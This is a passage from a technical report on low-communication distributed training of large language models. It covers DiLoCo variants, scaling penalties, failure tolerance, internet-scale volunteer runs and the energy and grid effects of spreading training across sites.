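| With fragments | 11 Gbps |
| With training during the exchange | 5.2 Gbps |
| With 4-bit values | 1.1 Gbps |

Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth than dense models for the same amount of computation, because the learners must exchange all the experts even though each token uses only a few. In simulation, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, still needed only about 4 Gbps, compared with a terabit per second for ordinary training.

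In real training runs, a model with a billion parameters reached the same loss, 2.45, after 250 billion tokens whether it used ordinary training or Streaming DiLoCo with two learners. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged about 11. With four learners, Streaming DiLoCo's loss was slightly higher, at 2.47.

Streaming DiLoCo also has to store the shared parameters and their momentum, which raises total memory use by two-thirds over ordinary training. Most of this extra data can stay in the servers' cheaper main memory until its fragment is due to be synchronized. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the chips would need only about 2% more memory.

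The three changes may depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a later paper on a related method, reports an attempt to let a 1.5-billion-parameter model train during exchanges without dividing it into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with settings closer to those of Streaming DiLoCo. Sending a small part of the model at a time may therefore keep training stable as well as smoothing the traffic. Two failed runs are limited evidence, but they give engineers reason to be careful about adopting only one of the changes.

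### What each extra learner costs

A company with ten sites would probably want at least ten learners, so it matters how quickly quality falls as their number grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight learners, tuning the settings separately for each combination. They kept total data at 20 tokens per parameter and had the learners exchange updates every 30 steps. They then used the results to choose settings for two larger models. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than in ordinary training.

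| Parameters | One learner | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo beats ordinary training at every model size tested even with a single learner, which has no other learners to exchange updates with, so the outer step evidently improves training by itself. A company could use the same outer step on one campus, so comparing split training with ordinary training understates how much splitting worsens the result. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss with eight learners was 1.1% higher than with ordinary training but 1.5% higher than with single-learner DiLoCo.

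Such differences sound tiny, but loss falls very slowly as models grow. In these experiments, the loss from ordinary training was proportional to *N*^−0.0953, where *N* is the number of parameters. Making up a 1.1% difference would take a model about 12% larger, trained on 12% more text, and therefore around 25% more computation. For four learners at 10 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 6%. (The extra computation also uses energy, which offsets part of any saving from spreading out.)

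Charles and colleagues summarized the DiLoCo results in one formula:

loss ≈ 19.226 × *N*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116

According to this formula, each doubling of the number of learners raises the loss by about 0.8%. The formula assumes the same percentage penalty for every model size, but in the table the penalty shrinks as models grow. A formula that let the penalty vary with model size more accurately predicted data the researchers had held back.

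If the penalty kept shrinking as models grew, large models could use many learners without performing worse. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each number of learners, and these curves imply that four learners would catch up with ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, and eight at around 10 billion. In tests at 4 and 10 billion parameters, however, four learners remained 0.3% behind. The researchers had predicted the settings for these two models instead of tuning them, so better settings might have closed the gap. Still, there is no direct evidence that the penalty for four or more learners disappears in large models.

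DiLoCo partly compensates for this because its best total batch size grows by about 27% each time the number of learners doubles, so a run can finish in fewer steps. But each doubling also shrinks each learner's batch by more than a third, which leaves less work to divide among the chips at each site.

Better merging could reduce the penalty for using more learners. Horoi and colleagues added momentum to the merging method Iso-C to make IsoLoCo, which they tested with up to 128 learners while holding total computation constant. IsoLoCo consistently beat DiLoCo, and its lead grew as they added learners. It came much closer to ordinary training but didn't fully match it. The most thoroughly tuned test used a model with only 178 million parameters.

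### Letting learners proceed without waiting

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all learners to take part in each exchange, so a slow or failed learner holds up the others, as a slow site does in ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed this requirement.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the learners send fragments to a central program called the synchronizer instead of exchanging updates directly. The synchronizer holds the shared parameters, performs the outer step and sends the results back. Each learner reports its step and token counts and keeps training. When a merged fragment arrives, the learner replaces its own version with it. The synchronizer does so little arithmetic that it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

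The synchronizer can merge a fragment once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most of Google's experiments the quorum was one, so a single working learner was enough to keep training going. But merging after every single report would waste the work of learners that were only a moment behind. The synchronizer therefore waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, as long as the delay doesn't hold anyone up. The spare time is:

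spare time = steps allowed for the exchange × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to merge)

Suppose an exchange may take two steps of 5 seconds each, or 10 seconds in total. If reaching the quorum takes 1 second and merging takes 4, the synchronizer can use most of the remaining 5 seconds to wait for more learners.

Learners that contribute to the same merge may have done different amounts of work, so the synchronizer gives each one a weight:

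weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

If one learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps, its weight is its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions, or 24 × 1 = 24. A second learner runs at half speed and processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps, so its weight is 12 × 1 = 12. A third has lost half its chips and processes 12 million tokens in 24 steps, using batches half the normal size, so its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. The third learner counts for less than the second because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

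Google's team also changed how the synchronizer averages updates to most of the model. Averaging nearly perpendicular updates produces a much shorter one, so the new rule averages their lengths and directions separately, then combines the two. This keeps the merged update about as long as a typical learner's. The change made little difference to text scores with eight learners, but with 16 it raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5.

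An experiment with two types of Google TPU chips shows why the grace window matters. The slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. The scores are averages over sets of text and image tests.

| Rule for merging | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge after one report | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
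| Merge after one report plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Merging after a single report kept all the chips busy but produced a much worse model. The grace window restored the model's quality without losing any time.

### Simulated failures

The more chips a cluster has, the more often one of them fails:

time between failures = average time between failures of one chip / number of chips

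Google's team assumed that each chip fails once a year. A cluster of 1.2 million chips would then have a failure every 26 seconds. The team simulated when chips would fail and return to service, and calculated the goodput.

| Setup | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner that stops at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner that continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
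| Two learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The second row represents the method Google used for Gemini 2.5. Each recovery takes tens of seconds, so at 1.2 million chips the next failure often occurs before the system has recovered from the last. With eight learners, a failure interrupts only an eighth of the chips. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips reach the same 88% goodput as one learner on 150,000. They would complete the same number of useful steps in about two-thirds of the time a single learner would take on the full cluster.

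The team arbitrarily chose a high failure rate for this simulation. Meta counted one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours on its Prometheus campus, or one every 5.4 years for each GPU. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 220,000 do in the simulation. Goodput would then be 80–88% with one learner and 96–98% with eight, a gain of roughly 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 30.

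These algorithms don't require the clusters to be far apart. A company could divide a single large campus into eight learners just to contain failures, and it would then have the software to run some of them at other sites.

Separate learners can also join partway through a run. In one test, Google's team started with four learners and increased to 16 for half of the total computation. The run took 38% less time than with four learners throughout, while ordinary training with the same extra chips cut the time by only 20%. A company could borrow chips at night from sites that serve users during the day.

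A learner that joins or returns after a long absence must first copy the full model and optimizer state from a healthy learner, which can require more bandwidth than the regular updates. Google's system allows 24 steps for the copy, or 120 seconds in the trillion-parameter example. Copying three 16-bit values per parameter in that time would require 400 Gbps, while sending 4-bit updates every 24 steps would require 33 Gbps. A slower link would still work, but the other learners would have to wait for the copy to finish.

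### Model quality

Goodput measures only how many steps the chips complete, so Google's team also trained real models. They used thousands of chips and removed parts of the batch to imitate the simulated failures. With eight learners, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, both without failures and at the failure rate of 1.2 million chips. Ordinary training without failures scored 70.1. On image tests, also without failures, the eight-learner model scored 58.8 and ordinary training scored 58.7.

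The largest model in the quality comparison had 9 billion parameters. With eight learners, it scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 with ordinary training. Mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters also performed about as well as they did with ordinary training.

These results look better than the 1.1% penalty that Charles and colleagues found for eight learners. The two studies are hard to compare because one measured loss and the other averaged test scores, which vary more by chance, so a small drop in efficiency could easily go unnoticed in them. Google also used newer merging rules and, in its 5-billion-parameter experiment, ten times as much text per parameter.

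Google's team then gave the 5-billion-parameter models further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Afterward, the model from eight learners scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and much higher on a math test (35.4 against 23.8). With only one model per method, these differences are weak evidence of which method is better. Outside Google, Acker and colleagues found in 2025 that their variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training, and that later training did not close the gap.

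### A test across four regions

Google's team tested the system over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread around the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Each step took about as long as when all eight learners shared one data center, because the exchanges, though slower, always finished while the chips were computing the next step.

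Ordinary synchronous training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The Decoupled DiLoCo team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived," because a company planning a large run would reserve extra bandwidth and the team had not. In NVIDIA's test, ordinary training over 1,000 kilometers kept 96% of its speed, which shows how much the connection matters. The regional test is good evidence that Decoupled DiLoCo works on whatever bandwidth is available, but not that ordinary training fails at a distance when a company has built the fiber for it.

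### How few bits an update needs

Compressing the outer gradients saves bandwidth, but too much compression can make the model much worse. When a Google team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with simulated failures, using 4 bits per value instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), a small study from November, examines the same question by focusing on the fiber link. Engineers design long-distance links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time, and Reddy asked whether training needs such a good connection. Reddy simulated four sites sending updates to a central hub over 1,000 kilometers of standard fiber. On a toy model with 22,000 parameters, sending 5 bits per value raised the loss by 0.4%, and sending 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. Missing 2% of the exchanges had no clear effect. Sending 5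 bits instead of 16 let the same link carry three times as many values per second, while tolerating more downtime added only 6%.

The hub also has to apply the same compressed update that it sends to the sites. In Reddy's toy task, the hub at first sent the sites a rounded update but applied the exact one to its own copy of the model. The copies gradually drifted apart, and the penalty for 4-bit values grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the rounded update too.

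A few bits must also arrive intact. In Reddy's format, the 32 values in each block share a number that sets their scale, and an error in that number can make all 32 wildly wrong. In a run with a 70-million-parameter language model, errors in one of every million scale bits ruined training. Random errors in 1% of the other bits did no measurable harm.

The same language model tolerated 1-bit values, which seems to contradict Google's result. But Reddy trained it for only 340 rounds, when it was still learning quickly, and ran each test once. Small errors probably matter more later in training, when the remaining improvements are also small. All of Reddy's links were simulated, and the 5-bit finding comes only from the toy model, so Google's test with 2 billion parameters is the better guide to what a language model needs.

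By the study's estimate, one wavelength of light could carry 158 billion 5-bit values per second over 1,000 kilometers. At that rate, an update for the trillion-parameter model would take about 6 seconds to send, once every 500 seconds. An update for Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model would take 456 seconds, slightly less than the 480 seconds that 100 of its training steps would take. Ordinary synchronous training of that model would need nearly 120 fiber pairs between neighboring sites, each carrying 64 wavelengths.

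## How large are the low-communication runs completed so far?

The largest published low-communication runs took place over the internet, on machines with many different owners. Google's largest published test of Decoupled DiLoCo by compute, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest internet run used around 16 times as much, or about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

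### Four runs over the internet

The table gives compute as six times parameters times tokens, except for Pluralis-8B, whose developer measured it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Link speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | About 0.3 Gbps (inferred) | MMLU 32.7% |
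| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | MMLU 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At most 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 up (stated) | MMLU 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | At least 0.2 Gbps down | Loss slightly above a centralized run |

INTELLECT-1, organized by Prime Intellect, combined DiLoCo with 8-bit updates on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 82% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) rates the finished model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and used a similar amount of compute. By this comparison, training over the internet reduced quality only slightly.

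Ranking runs by compute alone can be misleading. Consilience, from Nous Research, used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) gave both models in *Covenant-72B*. Its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that its training text included code and languages other than English, which help little on English tests.

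*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that trained a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 16 separate GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B had up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. They trained separately for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates. To shrink an update, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

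64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

Participants sent 146 times less data than if they had sent every value at 32 bits. They recorded what they left out and added most of it to later updates.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The stated link speeds don't fit this figure. One update is about 16 gigabits, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second (Mbps). Each participant also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The stated speeds are upper limits, so the exchange should have taken at least that long, and the chips would have been busy only about 60% of the time. The reported time roughly fits if the speeds are really in megabytes per second, which would be eight times as fast. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence for training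 over links of several gigabits per second, but weaker evidence for training over a home connection.

Anyone with the hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system called Gauntlet paid participants for useful work. In each round, a central validator tested some of the updates by measuring how much they improved the model on small samples of text. It also checked whether an update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. An update copied from someone else would not, and the participant would receive a negative score. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them.

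Covenant-72B compares well with older models trained on ordinary clusters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6%, below K2's 82.9% and LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B had newer training data, and the last part of its training included instruction examples and math, which tend to raise test scores. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the training method, but it would probably have revealed a serious loss of quality.

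### Who supplied the computing for Pluralis-8B

Covenant-72B needed participants with data center chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on mostly consumer hardware, organized by Pluralis Research. A gaming card can't hold a model with 8.6 billion parameters and everything needed to train it, so Pluralis split the model into seven pipeline stages and gave each machine one. Ordinary pipeline traffic would have overloaded the connections, because every portion of text produces 671 megabits of intermediate results at each boundary between stages. Pluralis redesigned the model so that machines could send these results in a form 100 times smaller. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters with one another in the background.

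Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered without intervention. The final loss was 2.41. A comparison run on a single cluster had slightly lower loss, but it lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Because both runs used the same compressed design, the comparison shows how using unreliable, scattered machines affected the loss, but not how compression did.

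The run also relied less on volunteers than you would expect from the number of machines. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and kept four of its own machines in each of the other five. If those machines were all the same type, the company supplied about 56% of the total computing capacity. That total was small, with a peak speed equal to about 40 H100s. The machines processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak capacity as an H100 cluster would have, so about 25 H100s in one data center could have done the same work in the same time.

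### The gap to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about 5-fold a year. The internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run, and Epoch AI calculated that they would take five and a half years to catch up with the frontier if both trends continued.

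Training runs over the internet have since fallen behind their earlier trend of 20-fold growth a year. Had that growth continued from INTELLECT-1, a run would have reached about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, 50 times the compute of Covenant-72B. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute rose 8-fold in about 15 months, or a little over 5-fold a year, which only matches the growth of frontier runs. Pluralis-8B, which finished three months later, was smaller than either. These figures come from a handful of projects, so one well-funded run could bring growth back toward the trend.

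The size of the gap today depends on what counts as the frontier.

| Measure of the frontier | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, largest known run in October 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 |
| What a one-gigawatt site could train, by Epoch AI's estimate | 3 × 10²⁷ | About 6,000 |
| Grok 4 plus 5-fold annual growth to December 2026 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | About 10,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, and no published run confirms it. But sites above a gigawatt now exist, so the gap is more likely to have widened than narrowed since December 2025. If the true figure is near 10,000 and the old growth rates returned, catching up would take six to seven years.

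Epoch AI also compared computing speeds and found that the network behind Covenant-72B was about 300 times slower than a leading data center. The gap may be larger, because Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, while the batch size and round length in the final report imply an average of about 7 × 10¹⁶ and a run of around 80 days. At 30% utilization, Colossus 2 would be more than 12,000 times as fast as that average.

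### Could volunteers catch up?

Bandwidth is probably not the decisive obstacle to larger runs, because low-communication methods remove most of the delay it causes. With ordinary synchronous training over a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbps, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train, because each of its 235,000 updates would take eight days. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's participants train a model eight times as large over the same connections, and Covenant-72B has since come close to that size.

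The harder problem is gathering enough chips. Suppose a network wanted to match Grok 4 in 100 days, with each chip working as fast as those in Covenant-72B:

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP / (8.6 million seconds × 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 115,000 B200s

That would be about 14,000 participants with eight chips each, compared with 17 in a typical round of Covenant-72B. Epoch AI extrapolates from Charles and colleagues' results that training with 10,000 learners would need six times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same quality. Nobody has tested close to that many. Fewer, larger participants would reduce the penalty, but a network of a few large data centers would no longer be much of a volunteer project.

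The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak in 2020. In 100 days at that speed, a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40 times the size of Covenant-72B's but 1/25 the size of Grok 4's. The peak was temporary, however, and *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts it at half that speed.

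Long, who works at Pluralis, agrees that unpaid volunteers will not be enough and argues for paying participants, as Bitcoin does. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, far more than any company's AI clusters. Long thinks a network that large could train the largest and therefore best models, and that the extra cost of training would matter little because the best model attracts most users. In the meantime, smaller specialized models could attract participants.

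Comparing Bitcoin with AI training by power use is too favorable, because mining equipment is cheap relative to the electricity it uses. Epoch AI values all of Bitcoin's equipment and sites at about $30 billion, or roughly $2 billion per gigawatt. The IEA estimates that an AI data center costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt, so the same $30 billion would pay for less than one gigawatt. Epoch AI uses a lower price and equates it with a full gigawatt. Bitcoin miners also work independently and can easily prove their work, whereas a training network has to merge everyone's work, check that it was honest, and earn enough from the finished model to pay for it all.

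Pluralis-8B offers some evidence that people want to contribute machines to such runs. The run admitted about 60 outside machines at a time and rejected 99.98% of 3.3 million requests to join, mostly because it was full. But the requests came from only 612 internet addresses, because waiting machines retried repeatedly. Admitting all 612 at once would have made the outside fleet ten times as large, but the whole network would still have had less capacity than a few hundred H100s.

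A network could also rent spare capacity in data centers. Companies owned about 15.7 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI wrote, and some of them sit idle at times. Renting even 2% of them would give a network enough computing power to rival the largest site of 2025. Epoch AI doubts that any project could gather that much. It concludes that training runs over the internet could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. These runs could still matter for regulation, because governments can easily find large data centers, but rules enforced through them would not reach a model trained on thousands of scattered machines.

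### Core Automation's run across 9,000 miles

A company that owns its chips doesn't need to recruit participants. It needs only one learner per site, perhaps two to ten in total, which is fewer than Covenant-72B used. It is unclear whether a model trained with little communication between sites would be as good as one trained in the ordinary way.

In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported in its *Hitchhiker's Guide to Training on Compute Islands* that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters some 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart. The clusters had different hardware, and a 25 Gbps link connected them. At equal compute, the model achieved about 1% lower bits per byte than a model trained the standard way.

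Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts well could be used to compress the text into a smaller file, and the measure gives the size of that file for each byte of the original:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A loss of 2.0 nats per token, at 4.5 bytes per token, is about 0.64 bits per byte, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

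A 1% improvement is small but useful. Ordinary training would need about 23% more compute to achieve it, based on the relationship between loss and model size that Charles and colleagues measured. This is a rough guide because their experiments used much smaller models without experts. In the same experiments, training with two learners beat ordinary training by only 0.1–0.2% on models of 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, so Core Automation's larger gain may come from other parts of its method. Splitting a run across two continents gives a model no new information, and a fair test of distance would also use the same method on a single cluster.

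The link was slow by data center standards. Sending a full gradient over it at 16 bits per parameter would take 20 seconds. With 5-second steps, ordinary synchronous training would therefore leave the chips idle about 80% of the time. Sending a 4-bit update every 100 steps would take 5 seconds out of every 500. Microsoft's network between its Fairwater campuses has up to 16,000 times the link's capacity. The distance adds only about 72 milliseconds of delay.

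The result comes from two learners, which is the easiest case because quality tends to fall as their number grows. Runs that use equal compute can also take different amounts of time, which matters to a company racing to release a model. Google's test had mixed results after further training, which suggests that better text prediction doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

The use of mixed hardware may be the most practical part of the test. Companies replace chips every few years, and a method that combines old and new clusters would let them keep using the old ones. Epoch AI lists this and tolerance of hardware failures among the reasons for Google's and Meta's research on such methods.

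### What is known about frontier models

No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained with a low-communication method. Developers' disclosures point to synchronous training. Google used it for Gemini 2.5, and the Muse Wonder models that Lee and colleagues describe were trained on a single campus. Sur and colleagues, who describe OpenAI's and Microsoft's network for synchronous pretraining, report that the latest frontier models were trained on it.

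This doesn't rule out low-communication training, because a developer could run synchronous training inside each site and merge the sites' updates only occasionally. The network inside each site would look the same. Published tests give some reason to try this, but they are far below frontier scale. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* trained on 141 billion tokens, which is less than 10²² FLOP. Even Covenant-72B is at least a factor of 1,000 below frontier scale. Over that range, the methods could start to lose quality, or they could improve, as they did when Charles and colleagues moved from tiny models to small ones.

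Large companies, unlike volunteers, can also buy enough fiber to keep training synchronously. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were pursuing faster networks between regions. A company with such a network would use low-communication training mainly to contain failures, combine different kinds of chips, or use a site that the fiber doesn't reach.

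## Would spreading training out use less energy, or only move it?

Spreading a training run over several sites mostly moves its electricity use and does little to reduce it. Splitting a run lowers the peak power at each site, which determines how large a grid connection the site needs. It can raise or lower the total energy the run uses, which depends on the amount of computation and the efficiency of the equipment. It can also raise or lower the strain on the grid, which depends on when the demand comes and how suddenly it changes, and emissions, which depend on which power plants meet the demand.

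### Energy per run

A facility that draws one gigawatt for 100 days uses:

1 GW × 100 days × 24 hours per day = 2,400 GWh = 2.4 TWh

Eight sites drawing 125 megawatts each would use as much energy as one campus if the run needed no extra computation, but low-communication training may need more. If eight learners require 1.5 times the compute to reach the same quality, the run would use 3.6 TWh, 50% more than on one campus. The company could then train for 150 days, or make each site 50% larger and still finish in 100. The larger sites would each need no more than 188 megawatts, just under the 200 megawatts above which American grid connections take longest.

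A factor of 1.5 is probably too high for large models. The losses that Charles and colleagues measured with eight learners imply a factor of about 1.4 for a model with 550 million parameters and 1.25 for one with 2.4 billion. In Google's later tests, training with eight learners scored about as well as ordinary training with the same amount of computation. If that holds at frontier scale, total energy use stays near 2.4 TWh.

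Separate learners also lose less time to failures. A gigawatt can run about 370,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. For a cluster of that size, Google's simulation and Meta's measured failure rate imply that splitting the run would shorten it by at most a tenth. It would cut energy use by a smaller share, because chips draw less power while stopped for a repair.

Separate learners can combine old and new hardware, but the older chips can add far more energy use than the learners save by handling failures better. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's GB200s do twice as much work per watt as H100s. A run that did half its computation on H100s would therefore use 50% more energy than one on GB200s alone. But spreading training out adds that energy only if the company would otherwise have switched the H100s off.

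| Case | Energy for the run |
|---|---|
| One campus | 2.4 TWh |
| Synchronous training across sites, 5% slower | 2.5 TWh |
| Eight learners, no penalty, fewer failures | 2.2 TWh or slightly more |
| Eight learners, 1.25 times the compute | 3.0 TWh |
| Eight learners, 1.5 times the compute | 3.6 TWh |
| No penalty, half the work on H100s | 3.6 TWh |

Each extra site also needs its own cooling, storage and support equipment. If the small sites had a PUE of 1.4 and the large campus 1.2, the same computation would take 17% more energy. The links between sites would use much less. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt ring would need about 345,000 optical modules. Even at an assumed 30 watts each, they would draw 10 megawatts, or 0.1% of the total.

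In a small experiment, Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026, *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*) measured the energy used to train a 561-million-parameter model at one site and across two sites that averaged their models every ten minutes. The single-site run used 36.0 kilowatt-hours and the two-site run used 36.1. Both runs processed the same amount of text, but the two-site model predicted text slightly worse, with a best perplexity of 15.2 instead of 14.7. Matching the single-site model's quality would have taken more training, and so more energy.

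### Communicating and computing at the same time

Chips can exchange data while they compute, which shortens each training step but raises their peak power. *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured this on single machines with several GPUs. Computing and exchanging data one after the other took 10.2% longer on average than doing both at once. Overlapping them raised peak power by up to 25% and slowed the computation by 18.9%, because the two tasks competed for memory and power.

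Higher peak power doesn't necessarily use more energy, since the peak may last only a moment. Based on the average figures, overlap saves energy if it raises a chip's average power by less than 10.2%.

Heat can cancel the benefit of overlap. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested clusters of up to 64 GPUs and found that overlap consistently raised peak temperatures. Overlap helped most in runs that used a lot of tensor parallelism. In some runs with long pipelines, the chips overheated and slowed down, so overlap helped little or even slowed training.

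The same experiments show that keeping heavy traffic local can save energy. For some models that require a lot of communication between chips, 32 H200s matched or beat 64 H100s in both speed and energy efficiency, because the H200s' larger memory let more of the traffic stay inside each server. Multi-site training also keeps the heaviest traffic local, within each site. Neither study measured links between sites, but learners that exchange updates only once every 100 steps should add little to the power chips already use for communication.

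### Spare capacity on the grid

Utilities build enough power plants for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much new demand the American grid could serve if the new users cut back during those peak hours. It uses hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions that cover 95% of the country's peak load.

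For each region, the researchers added a constant load from new users to every hour and checked when total demand exceeded the highest summer or winter peak on record. In those hours, the new users would have to cut their consumption by the excess. The researchers then increased the load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new users could consume in a year.

| Share of energy cut | New load | Hours a year with some cutback | Average length of a cutback |
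|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown, the figure Epoch AI uses when it cites the study. But the cutbacks would be spread over 85 hours. On average, new users could keep at least half their load in 88% of those hours and at least three-quarters in 60%.

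The estimate covers power plants but not the transmission network. A data center could avoid raising a region's peak and still overload the line that serves it, so Norris and colleagues warn against reading 76 gigawatts as the amount that could connect without new lines. The estimate also leaves out how long plants take to start and how fast they can change output. It may be too low for some regions, because it doesn't count the reserve capacity that utilities keep above past peaks.

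Some of the headroom has probably gone since 2024, because every new user that can't cut back raises the peak. PJM accounted for 13 of the 76 gigawatts, but its auction for 2028–29 fell short of its reliability requirement. A data center that shuts down at peak times would not add to this shortfall, but it might have to cut back more often than the study calculated.

This capacity is scattered across the country, so spreading training out makes it easier to use. A company could also use less power from the grid by running on-site generators, which would keep the chips working but could add emissions.

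### Whether a training run can cut back

Mild power cuts reduce speed only a little. Ardestani and colleagues projected that lowering a GB200's power limit by 25%, from 1,200 to 900 watts, would reduce its performance by only 12%. GPUs account for a little over 70% of a rack's power, so this would save about 18% of the rack's power. Deeper cuts would require pausing some of the chips.

In ordinary synchronous training, a cutback at one site can slow all the others. If eight sites each cut back for 85 hours a year and never at the same time, there would be a cutback somewhere for 680 hours, or 8% of the year. The operator could limit the slowdown by giving the affected site a smaller share of the batch or dropping it for a few hours. A cutback at one site can also slow the others under Streaming DiLoCo, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, but not under Decoupled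 DiLoCo.

Companies have begun to test such cutbacks. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a project with the software company Emerald AI and the British grid operator National Grid in which AI data centers automatically cut their power use during peak demand while keeping priority work running. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in a favorable result.

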